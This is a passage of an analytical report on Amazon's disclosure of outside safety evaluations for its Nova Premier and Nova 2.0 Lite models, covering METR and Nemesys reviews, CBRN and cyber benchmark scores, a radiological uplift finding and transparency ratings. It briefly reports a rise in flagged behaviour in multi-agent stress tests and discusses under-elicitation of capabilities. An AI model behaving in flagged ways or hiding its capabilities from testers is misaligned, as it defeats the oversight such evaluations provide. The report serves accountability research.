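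Amazon and METR also disagree about whether Amazon paid METR. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it contracts and pays its outside evaluators, and listed METR among them. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. METR is probably right, because its statement is more specific and Amazon's reads like a general one about all its vendors. There is no similar reason to doubt that Amazon paid Nemesys, which is on the same list.

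Neither assessor seems to have published its own account of the Premier work. METR's *Featured Research* lists assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek but none of a Nova model, although METR names Amazon as a past partner in piloting risk assessments. Nemesys does publish research in its field, including *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test of whether AI models could help someone misuse bacteria. The paper is good evidence of the firm's expertise, but not of what it found at Amazon.

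Readers therefore have the assessors' findings only in Amazon's words. There is some reason to trust its account. Amazon published the 61 per cent failure rate, the rise in flagged behaviour from Pro to Premier, METR's dismissal of the model's solutions and METR's request for tests without filters. Most of this was unflattering, and the Framework did not require Amazon to publish any of it.

Amazon did not publish the terms on which the assessors worked. Stanford CRFM gave the company a point for naming the parties it had contracted but withheld another for this omission. The terms would show whether the assessors could publish their findings without Amazon's permission, and whether Amazon could change what they wrote.

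## October 2025 onwards: a second evaluation, a report to the OECD and outside ratings

In autumn 2025 Amazon answered a long public questionnaire about how it manages AI risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs this voluntary exercise, which grew out of the G7 countries' joint work on advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 31 October on one OECD page and 4 November in a second copy of Amazon's answers.

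One question that comes close to Commitment VIII is whether the company uses independent outside expertise to assess risks and, if so, how. Amazon answered yes and gave five examples, most of which restate the Framework. The sentence about partnering with governments, experts and industry peers is nearly identical, and the example about industry forums shares its heading with a Framework passage that Amazon cites elsewhere in its answers. The other examples cover academic funding, in-house safety research and a network of internal and external red teamers. Amazon did not name an outside tester of a Nova model or give a finding in any of the five.

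Amazon was more specific in an answer about handling vulnerabilities, where it named Nemesys Insights and METR as having verified its tests of Nova Premier. The Framework could not have included this because it came out before Premier did, but it was already in the July evaluation. The information about standards bodies and donations goes furthest beyond the Framework.

The OECD also asked how companies share the results of risk evaluations with governments and others. This question relates to the part of Commitment VII about briefing trusted actors. Amazon mentioned "government engagements" but named no agency and described no exchange, so its answer doesn't show whether officials in Washington have seen more than the public has.

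### Whether any government tests Nova

Amazon told the OECD that it engages with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also named two bodies linked to NIST, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had committed $5 million in computing credits to the consortium and £5 million to the Alignment Project, a research effort led by the UK AI Security Institute. These are substantial contributions to safety research, but funding an institute or sitting on its committees does not necessarily mean letting it test a model. Amazon mentioned CAISI in an answer about technical standards and did not say that it evaluated Nova.

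Amazon was much clearer in its answers to Stanford CRFM, writing, "We do not coordinate evaluations with any government entities or AI Safety Institutes." The question was about evaluations after release, but Amazon did not limit its reply to those. The graders finalised their scores before October 2025, so the statement describes Amazon's position up to then. The company could have signed an agreement with either institute since.

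Stanford CRFM gave Amazon a point for this answer because the index rewards disclosure, whatever the practice disclosed. Commitment VIII is also about disclosure, and a plain statement that no government evaluates the models is a good example of it. But Amazon made the statement on a university's scoring sheet, where few customers would look. Its answer to the OECD about outside expertise mentioned government partnerships and left the statement out, so a reader could easily conclude that governments do evaluate the models.

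According to the same sheet, Amazon rewards outsiders who report security flaws in its AI products, but they must agree not to share details of their findings with any third party. Someone who found a dangerous weakness in Nova through this programme therefore could not publish the details. Amazon has also not disclosed whether it would sue researchers who test its models in good faith.

Amazon also said that it gives nobody specialised access to Nova models. It can't have meant this quite literally, since it told the same graders about a private beta for outside customers. If the statement covers its paid assessors, they worked with much the same filtered model that customers use, which would fit METR's observation that safety filters were on during some of the Premier tests.

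### The second evaluation: Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon launched Nova 2.0 Lite in December 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) followed in January 2026 and concluded that the model was below all three Critical Capability Thresholds and safe to release. The gap was shorter than the two to three months for Premier, but customers could again use the model before they could read the full evidence.

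Despite its name, Nova 2.0 Lite is roughly as capable as Premier on the tests that bear on chemical and biological weapons. Krishna and colleagues gave these scores, where 1 would be perfect:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| WMDP, biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
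| BioLP-Bench (biology protocols) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both beat the average score of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory work with viruses, and the experts averaged only 22.1 per cent even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues reported the experts' score but did not compare it with the models' scores. The results don't show that either model reached the CBRN threshold, because answering written questions is very different from helping a beginner succeed in a laboratory. But they make it more important to test what people can do with the models' help.

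### Nemesys finds uplift in one field

Nemesys ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. Its published work on Nova Premier had used 120 prompts, all about biology. Amazon had said in July that these studies would become more rigorous with later models, and they did at least grow in scale.

Nemesys concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological field, where help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its safety filters and its monitoring for relevant topics. This is the clearest published case of Amazon changing a model's protections because of an outside assessor's finding.

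Amazon published very little about the study itself, leaving out the size of the uplift, the tasks, and what the comparison group could use. It called the work both an uplift study and a red-teaming exercise, which are different things. The number of participants is also hard to interpret without knowing the study's design. If Nemesys divided 800 people evenly among the four fields and gave the model to half the people in each, every field would have had 100 people with the model and 100 without. If about half of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 14 percentage points. With that margin, a 10-point uplift in chemistry could easily have gone unnoticed, and the "meaningful" uplift in the radiological field could have been 20 points or 50.

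Amazon had at least published how often Premier answered prompts it should have refused, so it gave more figures for a small exploratory study than for one with nearly 800 people. Security is a weak excuse for withholding figures, because the dangerous part would be the content of the plans. Amazon had already revealed which field the model helped with, and a percentage would not have helped an attacker much.

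The word "overall" also needs explaining. Krishna and colleagues reported that the model was below the risk threshold in the chemical, biological and nuclear fields, but gave no separate verdict for the radiological one. A model crosses the Framework's threshold if it enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and a radiological weapon alone would be enough. Better planning falls well short of that, so the overall verdict is probably right, but Amazon could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence about the radiological field.

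It is also unclear whether Amazon added the new protections before or after the December launch. If they came later, the first customers used the model without them. Amazon reported no test of whether the stronger filters worked, although this is what the Framework's safeguards evaluation is for. Amazon said the results in the other three fields confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests that its existing filters were on during the study. If so, the lack of uplift in biology, like some of the Premier results, may reflect refusals more than ability.

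### METR speaks for itself

The January report gives METR's assessment in METR's own words, which Amazon had not done for Premier. METR believed that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It based this mainly on "evaluation results that Amazon shared with us", which were transcripts from RE-Bench and scores on standard benchmarks.

For Premier, METR had also re-scored submissions by hand and read simulation logs. It mentioned neither this time, so the review may have been lighter. Amazon again did not describe METR as running its own tests.

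METR received two kinds of information that were absent from Amazon's account of the earlier round. One helped it rule out severe under-elicitation, in which testers fail to draw out what a model can do. The other put an upper limit on how long Amazon had used the model internally before releasing it, which matters because the Framework's deployment rules may not cover internal use. METR said the information made it more confident that Amazon's results did not "severely underestimate" the risks, which leaves room for a modest underestimate. Amazon published neither the information nor the time limit.

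Readers can now compare Amazon's summary with METR's own words, and the two don't quite match. Krishna and colleagues wrote that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR did not say that. It gave a view on only one of the three thresholds and did not address weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon had used almost the same sentence about Premier, when readers had no statement from METR to compare it with.

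The RE-Bench transcripts support METR's conclusion and suggest that Nova 2.0 Lite is not close to replacing a team of AI researchers. In one task, it had to repair a damaged language model using a healthy one as a guide. It copied the relevant numbers from the healthy model without checking that the two models' tables were the same size, and the attempt failed. In another task, it eventually found, by trial and error, a valid way to speed up a training script. In a third, it kept redesigning a model without training it.

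But Amazon left out the results of the multi-agent stress tests that Krishna and colleagues list among their methods. Readers of the Premier evaluation therefore can't tell whether the rise in flagged behaviour from Pro to Premier continued with Nova 2.0 Lite.

### No named outsider in cybersecurity

Amazon again named no outside assessor for cyberattacks. Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5 per cent better than Pro on Cybench's forty hacking challenges when testers guided it through the steps. If Amazon meant percentage points, Lite solved three more challenges than Pro. Most of the improvement came on the easy ones.

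Testers also tried the model on Hack The Box, which provides realistic practice networks for security specialists. They first let it work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security and no material help for a moderately skilled attacker looking for new, valuable weaknesses. Amazon had said that its own staff did this work for Premier. This time it referred only to "expert red teams", who were probably employees again. Under Commitment VIII, Amazon should have made clear who they were.

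Krishna and colleagues also misstated the cyber threshold at one point, describing it as the ability to help "a non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses. The Framework sets it at helping a moderately skilled attacker. Turning a beginner into a capable attacker takes more help, so a model could stay below the misstated threshold and still cross the real one. The conclusion to the manual tests uses the correct standard, which suggests the error was a drafting slip.

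### Later models, the yearly review and new laws

Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other follow-up models in the Nova family "as they are made generally available". This is more definite than the Framework's promise of some evaluation information around a launch, but it excludes models available only in preview. Full reports are known for two models, Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite. Whether Amazon has kept the promise for models released since January 2026 is unconfirmed.

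The two reports don't fully cover some products. Nova Act, which lets customers build agents that carry out tasks in software interfaces, runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Amazon called the evaluation "indicative" of that version too. This is reasonable for general knowledge of chemistry or hacking, but less convincing for behaviour, since Amazon adapted the model for a product that acts on a user's behalf. Nova Sonic, a speech model, launched in April 2025, two months after the Framework. Amazon pointed the OECD to a technical report on Sonic but gave Premier as its example of an evaluation under the Framework. If Amazon doesn't consider Sonic a frontier model, it could say so.

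Amazon had promised to review the Framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. The OECD answers and the January report both cite the original February 2025 edition, which means Amazon judged Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite against the same thresholds. No later revision has been confirmed.

New laws may matter more than another edition of a voluntary policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions two, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The California law took effect in January 2026, a few weeks after Nova 2.0 Lite went on sale. Under this law, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators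 took part. In substance, the law makes much of Commitments VII and VIII a legal duty and adds the deadline they lack.

The law counts a model as frontier only if its developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train it. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it does not publish its training compute, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the law covers any Nova model. The European law also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, among other things. But most of the resulting information goes to regulators, so Amazon could comply without telling the public much more about its safety tests.

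### What the outside ratings measure

Wan and colleagues published their index in December 2025. It scores thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, each worth one point. Amazon scored 39 for Nova Premier, just below the average of 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Amazon's total fell by two points from 2024, while the average fell from 58 to about 40. The graders also replaced many of the indicators and made some harder to meet, so the small drop is weak evidence that Amazon became more secretive. Amazon and the other four Frontier Model Forum members in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

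Most of the index has little to do with severe risks. Amazon earned only 6 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model, such as training data, electricity and water. It earned half the points in each of the other two parts, which cover the model itself and what happens once people use it. A company could gain a dozen points by describing its data and energy use without disclosing anything new about its weapons-related safety tests.

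The five indicators on risk are the most relevant to the Seoul Commitments. Amazon earned points on two of them, for listing the risks it considered and for naming the parties it hired to evaluate those risks. Of the three it missed, the one on the terms of outsiders' work is the fairest basis for criticism under Commitment VIII. Amazon also earned a point for publishing its risk thresholds, regardless of how high they are.

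One indicator is whether a company lists all its commitments to governments. Amazon listed its Seoul summit commitments but got no point because it left out its voluntary pledges to the White House. The graders checked only whether the list was complete, not whether Amazon had kept the promises on it. They also scored only Premier, so the 39 points do not reflect Nova 2.0 Lite or METR's published statement.

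SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, also issued ratings in October 2025. Its grade for Amazon remains unconfirmed. The grade would not show whether Amazon kept Commitments VII and VIII, because those depend on what a company discloses, however strong or weak its safeguards are. A company with excellent safeguards could break both by keeping its tests and testers secret.
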